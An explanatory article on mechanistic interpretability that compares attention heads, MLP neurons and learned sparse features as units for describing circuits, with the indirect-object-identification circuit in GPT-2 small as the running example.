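# How the choice of analysis unit shapes which circuit components researchers name

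## What a circuit is and the units it can be built from

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the calculations inside the network. For a language model, a program that predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) of a text, the explanation is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Researchers must first decide what counts as a part, because a model can be divided in more than one way. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, divides into 144 parts of one kind, about 37,000 of another, or roughly a million of a third. The kind of part researchers choose is the unit of analysis, and their explanation can name only parts of that kind.

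GPT-2 small correctly continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this with attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In its account, head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the end of the sentence, so the paper called it a name mover head. The label is still used in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), where heads 9.6 and 9.9 are the core of an experiment on disturbing parts of a network. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task in the same model with sparse features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that an auxiliary network learns. It reported name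 mover *features* and matched them to heads 9.6 and 9.9. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) drew a graph for another case of name copying, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that graph, arrows run from "Sally" features to the "Sally" output, and none of the nodes is an attention head.

"Head 9.6 copies the name" and "a feature for this name raises the score of this name" can both be true descriptions of the same kind of event. Comparing them requires knowing what heads and features are, and how researchers test whether either matters.

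### Inside a transformer layer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in this case, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention layer, made of several heads, followed by an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older name for a simple feed-forward network). Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. For layer $l$ and token position $t$, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions in essentially this form:

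$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Substituting one layer into the next gives the final vector as a plain sum of the token's starting vector $e^{(t)}$ (its embedding), every head's output and every MLP block's output:

$$x_{final}^{(t)} = e^{(t)} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)} + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

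A last matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, one can project a single head's term onto the direction for "Mary" to measure how much that head directly contributes to the "Mary" logit. Wang and colleagues did this for their name mover heads, but cautioned that the results are not correctly scaled because of a normalisation step just before the unembedding.

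An attention head does two things. It decides which earlier positions to read from, and it decides what to copy from them. The first decision yields the attention pattern, a table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The second is a fixed matrix. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(x^T W_Q^T W_K x\right)$$

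Elhage and colleagues call the part with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (query and key) the QK circuit and the part with $W_O$ and $W_V$ (output and value) the OV circuit. Each is half of one head, so "circuit" has a narrower meaning here than above. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, which is why a researcher can treat a single head as a part.

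The MLP block works at one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and projects back down:

$$a = \sigma(W_{in}\, x), \qquad m = W_{out}\, a$$

A neuron is one entry of $a$, together with the fixed column of $W_{out}$ that it scales. A block usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Neurons are easy to confuse with the entries of $m$, which earlier comparisons used as their baseline, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The distinction matters because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of $a$ separately, which gives those axes a special status (a "privileged basis"), whereas one could rotate the space of $m$, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to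 it, without changing the model's behaviour.

### How researchers test a part

Wang and colleagues represent a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its calculation, such as heads or neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, because a component may matter at one position and do nothing at the next.

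The simplest way to test a node is to ablate it, or switch it off, and see how the model's performance suffers. Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the node's usual output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the node's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts, such as which name a head outputs, while keeping what they have in common, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

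Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copies one part's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

Suppose the logits on the clean prompt above are 15 for "Mary" and 12 for "John". The logit difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". Suppose the difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is now −3. If copying one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference from −3 to −1.5, the patching effect is 1.5, a quarter of the 6 points that separate the two prompts. Copying the head's activation from the corrupted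 run into the clean run might lower the difference from 3 to 1, an effect of 2. The two effects need not be equal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first direction denoising, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second noising, which tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

The same guide recommends logits over probabilities because most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

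Patching is slow when there are many parts. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) sets out, $n$ prompts and $k$ parts need on the order of $nk$ runs of the model. That is bearable for 144 heads and much less so for 37,000 neurons. Researchers who want small units therefore tend to estimate the effect from gradients instead, a method they call attribution patching. For a part $c$ with activation $a_c$, clean prompt $x$, corrupted prompt $x'$ and logit difference $L$, the estimate is

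$$\left(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\right)^{T} \frac{\partial L(x')}{\partial a_c}$$

In the example, if the head's activation is a single number, 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 1.2, the estimate is (2.0 − 0.5) × 1.2 = 1.8. The real patch gave 1.5. The estimate is too high because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from the corrupted run, while the true curve flattens. According to *RelP* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every part at once.

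These estimates lose some accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for the edges of a graph and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. Two corrections are common. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input; *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the version for edges. Relevance patching, which *RelP* introduced, keeps a single backward pass but changes the rules for propagating the gradient through nonlinear steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as the same product of activation difference and gradient, with the gradient taken through a "replacement model" whose forward calculation is unchanged.

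All of this scores parts one by one. To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. Arora and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the circuit alone, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every node ablated. If the three values are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. The baseline depends on the unit: with neurons as the nodes, attention heads go on working even in the "empty" circuit. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline. The full model's mean logit difference on their task was 3.56, the circuit's fell short of it by 0.46, and they reported that the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. A faithfulness of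 0.87 from one paper and 0.87 from another can thus be different measurements.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit components the model uses. If two identical mechanisms run in parallel and either is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one of them scores perfectly on faithfulness. Completeness tests check for such omissions. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues set a harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after any subset of the circuit is removed from both.

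### Learned features: SAEs and transcoders

Unlike heads, MLP blocks and neurons, sparse features are not part of a model's architecture. Researchers introduced them because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that each responds to several unrelated concepts and no short label fits it. The leading explanation is superposition. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. This can work because a space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at exact right angles but a great many that are nearly so, and any given text involves few of the concepts at once. If this explanation is right, the natural units are directions, which researchers have to find. Ameisen and colleagues note that whole heads and MLP blocks also play many unrelated roles across different texts.

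A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Ge and colleagues, for an activation $x$,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the feature's direction. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards an accurate copy of $x$. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because an SAE reconstructs its own input, it describes what the vector contains at one place in the model but doesn't explain how the model computed it.

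This becomes awkward when a researcher wants to connect features before an MLP block with features after it. The path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and any connection found on one prompt may not hold on the next. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the block. It has the same form as an SAE and a different target:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

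Here $x$ is the input of the MLP block and $y$ its output. Each transcoder feature therefore reads along one direction in the residual stream (its encoder vector) and writes along another (its decoder vector). Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of a feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token is the activation of $i$ multiplied by the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector with $j$'s encoder vector. If the activation is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, feature $i$ adds 0.6 to the input of feature $j$. Only the activation depends on the prompt, since the dot product is computed from the weights alone.

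Neither kind of feature has a name when training ends, so researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a possible pattern in 8 of each, and no pattern in 1 transcoder feature and 4 SAE features. A feature's label is therefore a person's interpretation of examples, much as "name mover" is a person's interpretation of what a head attends to and copies.

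A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes one step further. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues give the activations at layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output there as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

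where JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sum means that all features up to layer $\ell$ share the work of reproducing that layer's block. When several layers of the model repeat or amplify the same signal, a single CLT feature can stand for the whole run. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

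| Unit | What one node consists of | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | a vector that the head adds to the residual stream | 144 in GPT-2 small |
| MLP block | a vector that the block adds to the residual stream | 12 in GPT-2 small |
| Neuron | one number and one output direction | 36,864 in GPT-2 small |
| SAE feature | one number and one direction in the vector it helps rebuild | 24,576 per SAE in Ge and colleagues, before pruning |
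| Transcoder feature | one number, one input direction, one output direction | 24,576 per MLP block in Ge and colleagues, before pruning |
| CLT feature | one number, one input direction, an output direction for its own and every later layer | up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one output on one prompt. They first replace the model's MLP blocks with the CLT. For the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with very high confidence. That match is too loose to explain a particular output, so they make two corrections for the prompt under study. They add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer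 and position, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The substitute then reproduces the original's activations and logits on that prompt exactly.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the added-back differences (error nodes) and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

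$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from one to the other, whether straight along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. At default settings it removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researcher then merges features that play similar roles into labelled groups, or supernodes.

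In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D matters here. The finished graph has three main paths. Each starts from one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", passes through features that promote that word's first letter, and ends at "DAG".

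"National" barely appears in that graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by influencing where heads attend, which their method leaves out because it treats attention patterns as constants. Elhage and colleagues had introduced this practice, called frozen attention, as a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every pattern, then run again with the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones. In a model without MLP blocks, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, which makes it far easier to analyse. A graph made with frozen attention can show which information moved between two positions, but not why the head attended there.

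Researchers freeze attention patterns with more than one kind of unit. Arora and colleagues also do so when they compute relevance-patching scores for neurons. Studies differ, too, in how they represent attention heads in the circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues keep them as nodes alongside transcoder features, while Ameisen and colleagues treat them as part of the edges.

Error nodes also leave gaps in circuits. They feed into features but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which scrambled spelling disguises a request for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so no one can trace what triggered the model's refusal. Ge and colleagues delete all error nodes before they look for a circuit, while Arora and colleagues let an error term join the SAE circuits they test if its attribution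 score is high enough. Allowing error terms makes it easier for a circuit to reach high faithfulness, but the circuit may then contain nodes that no one can interpret.

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the original model, and the substitute may produce the right numbers by a different mechanism. Researchers therefore need to check that the mechanisms match, which isn't necessary for a circuit of heads or neurons in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call this match mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of such a graph is more reliable evidence about the original model than a path from its first layers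 to its last.

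## How attention heads received names and MLPs mostly did not

Elhage and colleagues (2021) found induction heads, the best-known named part of a transformer, in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. These heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the surname consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous token head in the first layer records at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in the next layer uses that record to attend to "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

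Researchers quickly named more heads after that. In 2022 Wang and colleagues added name mover heads, duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads. Duplicate token heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and S-inhibition heads make the repeated name in a sentence (the subject, hence the S) a less likely answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two additions from 2023. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a token they attend to if the model is already predicting it with confidence. Such a head keeps the model from repeating "love" after "All's fair in love and". In GPT-2, Llama 2 and the Pythia models, Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "one" into "two".

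*Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, mentions about forty names for attention heads. Among them are function vector heads, which Todd and colleagues described in 2023 and whose combined output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues had identified by 2024, locate a specific passage in a long text. Some names overlap, such as "amplification heads" and "correct heads", which both strengthen the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The survey deliberately leaves MLPs out of its classification, so the length of its list can't show that researchers neglected them.

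Researchers are still sorting heads into types. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) sorted them partly with a program that checked whether the current token, the next token and the most-attended token fit a template for induction, bracket matching or a memorised phrase. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked heads in turn and classified them as English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic or miscellaneous.

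### Neurons with names, blocks without

Researchers were naming neurons before transformers existed. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) cites 2015 work on recurrent language models in which single neurons tracked line length, brackets and quotation marks. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that transformer MLP blocks work as key-value memories. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the residual stream. Its output column is the value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern occurs. This is a general description of neurons, like "moves information" for attention heads.

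Other labels refer to particular neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to find knowledge neurons, which contribute to recalling specific facts. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) identified neurons whose activity is informative about a task such as judging sentiment. It also tested whether these neurons were simply responding to emotive words, and found that the words most closely related to the top neurons conveyed no sentiment.

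Gurnee and colleagues (2024) suggested that entropy neurons adjust a model's confidence, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explained how. Entropy neurons write along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they favour no particular token. But they lengthen the residual vector, so the normalisation step before the unembedding shrinks its other components, which brings the logits closer together. The same paper also identified token frequency neurons, which push the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token.

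Researchers have named neurons in MLPs too, and Ferrando and colleagues list at least as many types of neuron as types of head. The gap between heads and MLPs is clearer in circuits. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote in 2024 that much circuit analysis had focused on attention head circuits, and gave copying, induction, copy suppression and successor heads as examples. A table in Rai and colleagues supports this. The induction circuit consists of two heads and the circuit behind "Mary" and "John" of 26. The circuits for gendered pronouns, for comparing years and for arithmetic combine heads with whole MLP blocks, and the one for subject–verb agreement consists of fewer than 100 SAE features. For arithmetic in Llama3-8B, the table lists 6 heads for addition and 20 for multiplication but "all" of the MLP blocks for both, so the analysis picked out particular heads without distinguishing among the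 MLP blocks.

The same review assigns roles to heads one type at a time, but treats MLP blocks mostly as a group that extracts features, stores knowledge and does arithmetic. This may partly reflect a real difference in what heads and MLPs do, and the choice of tasks probably matters too, but the standard way of naming components also favours heads.

### How a head gets its name

Rai and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues came to call head 9.9 of GPT-2 small a "name mover". Wang and colleagues first chose the behaviour and generated prompts that elicit it. They then defined the graph, with one node for each head at each token position. They left MLP blocks out of the graph, so the search could not find an MLP.

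Next they scored the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a component sends along one chosen route, in this case from a head directly to the logits. Based on these scores, they kept 26 of the model's 144 heads.

Wang and colleagues looked at the attention pattern of head 9.9 and saw that it attends strongly to "Mary". This suggested that the head attends to the correct name and copies whatever it attends to, and they tested both claims. The more the name movers attended to the correct name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test copying, they took the residual stream at a name after the first layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For name mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95%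 of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

Only the scoring step carries over to MLP blocks, which researchers can patch as easily as heads. An MLP block reads from a single position, so it has no attention pattern from which researchers could form a hypothesis, and it has no OV matrix with which to test one. In GPT-2 small, its output is a sum over 3,072 neurons whose activity changes from prompt to prompt. Researchers can convert the output on one prompt into logits to see which tokens it promotes, but this doesn't let them predict what the block will promote on the next prompt. A high-scoring block therefore tends to be known only by its layer number, such as "MLP 10" in the literature on GPT-2 small.

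The procedure works better for a single neuron. The passages that activate it most strongly can take the place of the attention pattern, and multiplying its output column by the unembedding shows which tokens it directly promotes. Elhage and colleagues thought this was a fairly clean way to reason about neurons, provided one could find interpretable ones. In some tasks, a plot of the neuron's activity against years or operands can replace the attention pattern instead.

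Several of the tests for heads also depend on an MLP block that doesn't appear in the label. The copying test above starts from the residual stream after the first layer, which includes the first MLP block's output. The test for successor heads passes each token through that block before applying the head's OV matrix. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found that the block's output has a numerical structure common to days, months and number words, and that the successor head acts on this structure. The literature calls the mechanism a successor head, though it could reasonably be described as a block that puts "Monday" into a numerical format and a head that moves it one step along.

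### The 2021 decision to leave MLPs out

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for studying models without MLP blocks. One was that attention heads posed a new problem, and studying them in isolation allowed a more elegant mathematical treatment. Earlier circuit research had dealt with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that has neurons but nothing like an attention head. The other reason was that they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they called a major weakness of their work.

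Researchers struggled to form hypotheses about what most MLP neurons did. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In theory, neurons should have been easier to interpret, because their privileged basis should encourage individual neurons to line up with individual concepts, and their large number should reduce the need to pack several concepts into one neuron.

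In their closing discussion, Elhage and colleagues limit how much of a transformer their results on heads can explain. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With the usual matrix shapes and a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, the four matrices of an attention layer have $4d^2$ entries in total, and the two matrices of an MLP block have $2 \times 4d^2 = 8d^2$. Elhage and colleagues thought that understanding attention alone would explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers and nobody can understand those heads without understanding the MLPs as well.

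In a February 2023 update, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, again called the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness. By then other researchers had reported that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and he wrote that the team was relieved not to be alone in finding this. There were isolated successes, such as Miller and Neo linking a single neuron to the word "an".

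So the most famous head name, "induction head", came from a setting in which only heads could receive names. Elhage and colleagues also found many induction heads in large models with MLP blocks, where they rely on previous token heads in the same way, so they are not an artefact of that setting. But the setting did affect which parts were missing from the vocabulary that later researchers adopted.

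### Few parts, a ready picture and a linear map

GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every attention head. The table shows how this affects patching one part at a time, assuming 100 prompts and a machine that runs the model 100 times a second. Treating each token position as a separate node would multiply the number of runs by the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Unit | Parts | Patched runs for 100 prompts | Time | Possible pairs of parts |
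|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 66 |
| Attention head | 144 | 14,400 | 2.4 minutes | 10,296 |
| Neuron | 36,864 | 3,686,400 | 10.2 hours | about 679 million |

Testing every neuron once is slow but feasible. Testing pairs is important when one component backs up another, because patching either alone may show no effect. At this speed, testing every pair of heads on one prompt would take less than two minutes, while testing every pair of neurons would take about 79 days.

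Gradient-based attribution removes most of the computation needed to score components, but someone still has to interpret the ones that score well. At five minutes each, a person could look at every head in GPT-2 small in 12 hours, but looking at every neuron would take 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. Language models can write the descriptions instead. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. But Ferrando and colleagues report a follow-up by Huang and colleagues in which the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

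The number of components can't be the whole explanation, since there are even fewer MLP blocks than heads. Their size also matters. Excluding biases, an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many parameters as a head, and a head has 128 times as many as a neuron. Researchers studying the MLPs' native units therefore have to choose between 12 blocks, which are probably too big to have a single function each, and 36,864 neurons, which are too many to examine individually. Heads are between the two in size, and a short label for one is at least plausible.

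Attention heads are also easier to visualize. Both axes of an attention pattern are labeled with the words of the prompt, so a reader can see directly that "to" attends to "Mary". At the same position, an MLP block produces 3,072 unlabeled numbers. To interpret one, a researcher has to collect passages that activate the neuron. Even then, the strongest activations may suggest a different meaning from the weaker ones, as Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021.

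The third convenience is that a head is a linear map once its attention pattern is fixed, so each token's contribution can be calculated separately and added up. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how much attending to each token in the vocabulary raises or lowers the logit of every token. With about 50,000 tokens, this table has some 2.5 billion entries, but a summary may be enough. Elhage and colleagues summarized it using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying is. By this measure, which requires no prompts, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

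The nonlinearity in an MLP block prevents this. Suppose one earlier part adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another subtracts 3. The neuron's input is −1, so its output is 0. Without the second part, the output would have been 2. The first part's effect therefore depends on what the second part does, and no fixed number can express it. Transcoders, described above, were a response to this problem.

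The contrast is somewhat unfair, because a head is linear only when the researcher holds its attention pattern, the nonlinear part, fixed. A researcher could similarly make an MLP block linear for a single prompt by recording each neuron's ratio of output to input and holding those ratios fixed. But describing the block would then take 3,072 ratios at every position, and the ratios have no more obvious meaning than the activations.

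Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that the two kinds of part are closer than they look. They showed that an attention head with an internal dimension of 1 can do the work of a neuron if it may attend only to its own token and to one extra "bias" token. Let $x$ be the neuron's input. The head gives its own token a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$, so after the softmax its own token has the weight $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The head copies $x$ from its own token and nothing from the bias token, which gives

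$$x \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \text{SiLU}(x)$$

For $x = 2$, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. SiLU is a common activation function, and a rescaled version of it stays within about 0.02 of GeLU, another common one.

Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads, and rewriting its MLP block in this way would add another 49,152. Huben and Morris conclude that the MLP layers of such a model are larger than its attention layers by 2:1 when measured in parameters and by about 500:1 when measured in heads. The second figure compares heads of very different sizes. GPT-3's own heads have an internal dimension of 128, so each layer has 12,288 attention dimensions and 49,152 neurons, a ratio of 1:4.

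Huben and Morris hoped that the conversion would let researchers apply their methods for heads to MLPs, and acknowledged that scale was the main obstacle. Another obstacle is that a converted neuron's attention pattern only shows how the weight divides between the token itself and the bias token, which is the neuron's activation in another form. Real heads are easy to read because they attend to other words in the prompt, which converted neurons don't do.

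### What an attention pattern can hide

The attention patterns that make heads convenient can also mislead. A head may give most of its attention to a token and read almost nothing from it. Induction heads attend to the first token when they find no earlier match, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a resting position. The vector a head reads from such a token tends to be short. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and reads a vector of length 0.1 there, that token contributes 0.09. A name token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred to display patterns in which each weight is multiplied by the length of the vector.

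MLPs can also affect how much heads attend to these resting positions. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons in GPT-2 that control how much a head in the following layer attends to the first token. The attention pattern shows that the head is inactive, but not that an MLP neuron helped to make it inactive.

An attention pattern also does not show what the head does with what it reads. A name mover head and a copy suppression head can both attend to "Mary", and their patterns might look the same, but the first raises the logit of "Mary" and the second lowers it. The OV test is therefore an important step in the procedure, and labels based on attention alone deserve less confidence.

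A third problem is that heads build on one another. An induction head's attention pattern gives a good idea of what that head does, but a previous token head's pattern only shows that it attends one token back. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who overlooked the link between the two would misunderstand the previous token head entirely and would not know what determines where the induction head attends. Their measure of such links contained a bug. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, a dependence missing from the original diagram.

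Finally, a head may do several things, but its label usually comes from one kind of prompt. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the top ten SAE features of every head in GPT-2 small and judged that only about 10% of heads had a single task. Kissane and colleagues found features unrelated to induction in the output of induction heads. If these results hold, polysemanticity is a problem for heads as well as neurons, and part of the difference in naming arises because researchers judge the two by different standards. They usually judge a neuron by the passages that activate it across a large body of text. Wang and colleagues judged head 9.9 by sentences in which someone gives something to Mary or John, so its name may describe only a small part of what it does.

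## Indirect object identification described by heads, features and directions

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary, who receives the bag, is the indirect object. The model has to predict the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated name 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap may come partly from the scoring, since it is easier for the right name to outscore one other name than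 every other token in the vocabulary.

Other researchers have since analysed the same behaviour in the same model with sparse features and with directions inside heads. This makes it a good case for seeing how a change of unit affects the names researchers give to components.

### The circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as three steps: find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They label five tokens: S1 (the first "John"), S1+1 (the token after it), S2 (the second "John"), IO ("Mary") and END (the last token, "to"). The table lists their seven classes of head, roughly in the order the model runs them.

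| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | at S1+1, attending to S1 | record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at S2, attending to S1 | signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at S2, attending to S1+1 | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at END, attending to S2 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
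| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at END, attending to IO | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at END, attending to names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | heads 0 and 7 in layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 in layer 10; heads 2 and 9 in layer 11 | at END, attending to names | mostly copy names, and matter more once the name movers are gone |

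The researchers found these heads in the opposite order. They started at the logits, found the name movers, then looked for heads that influenced the name movers, and continued this way back to the early layers.

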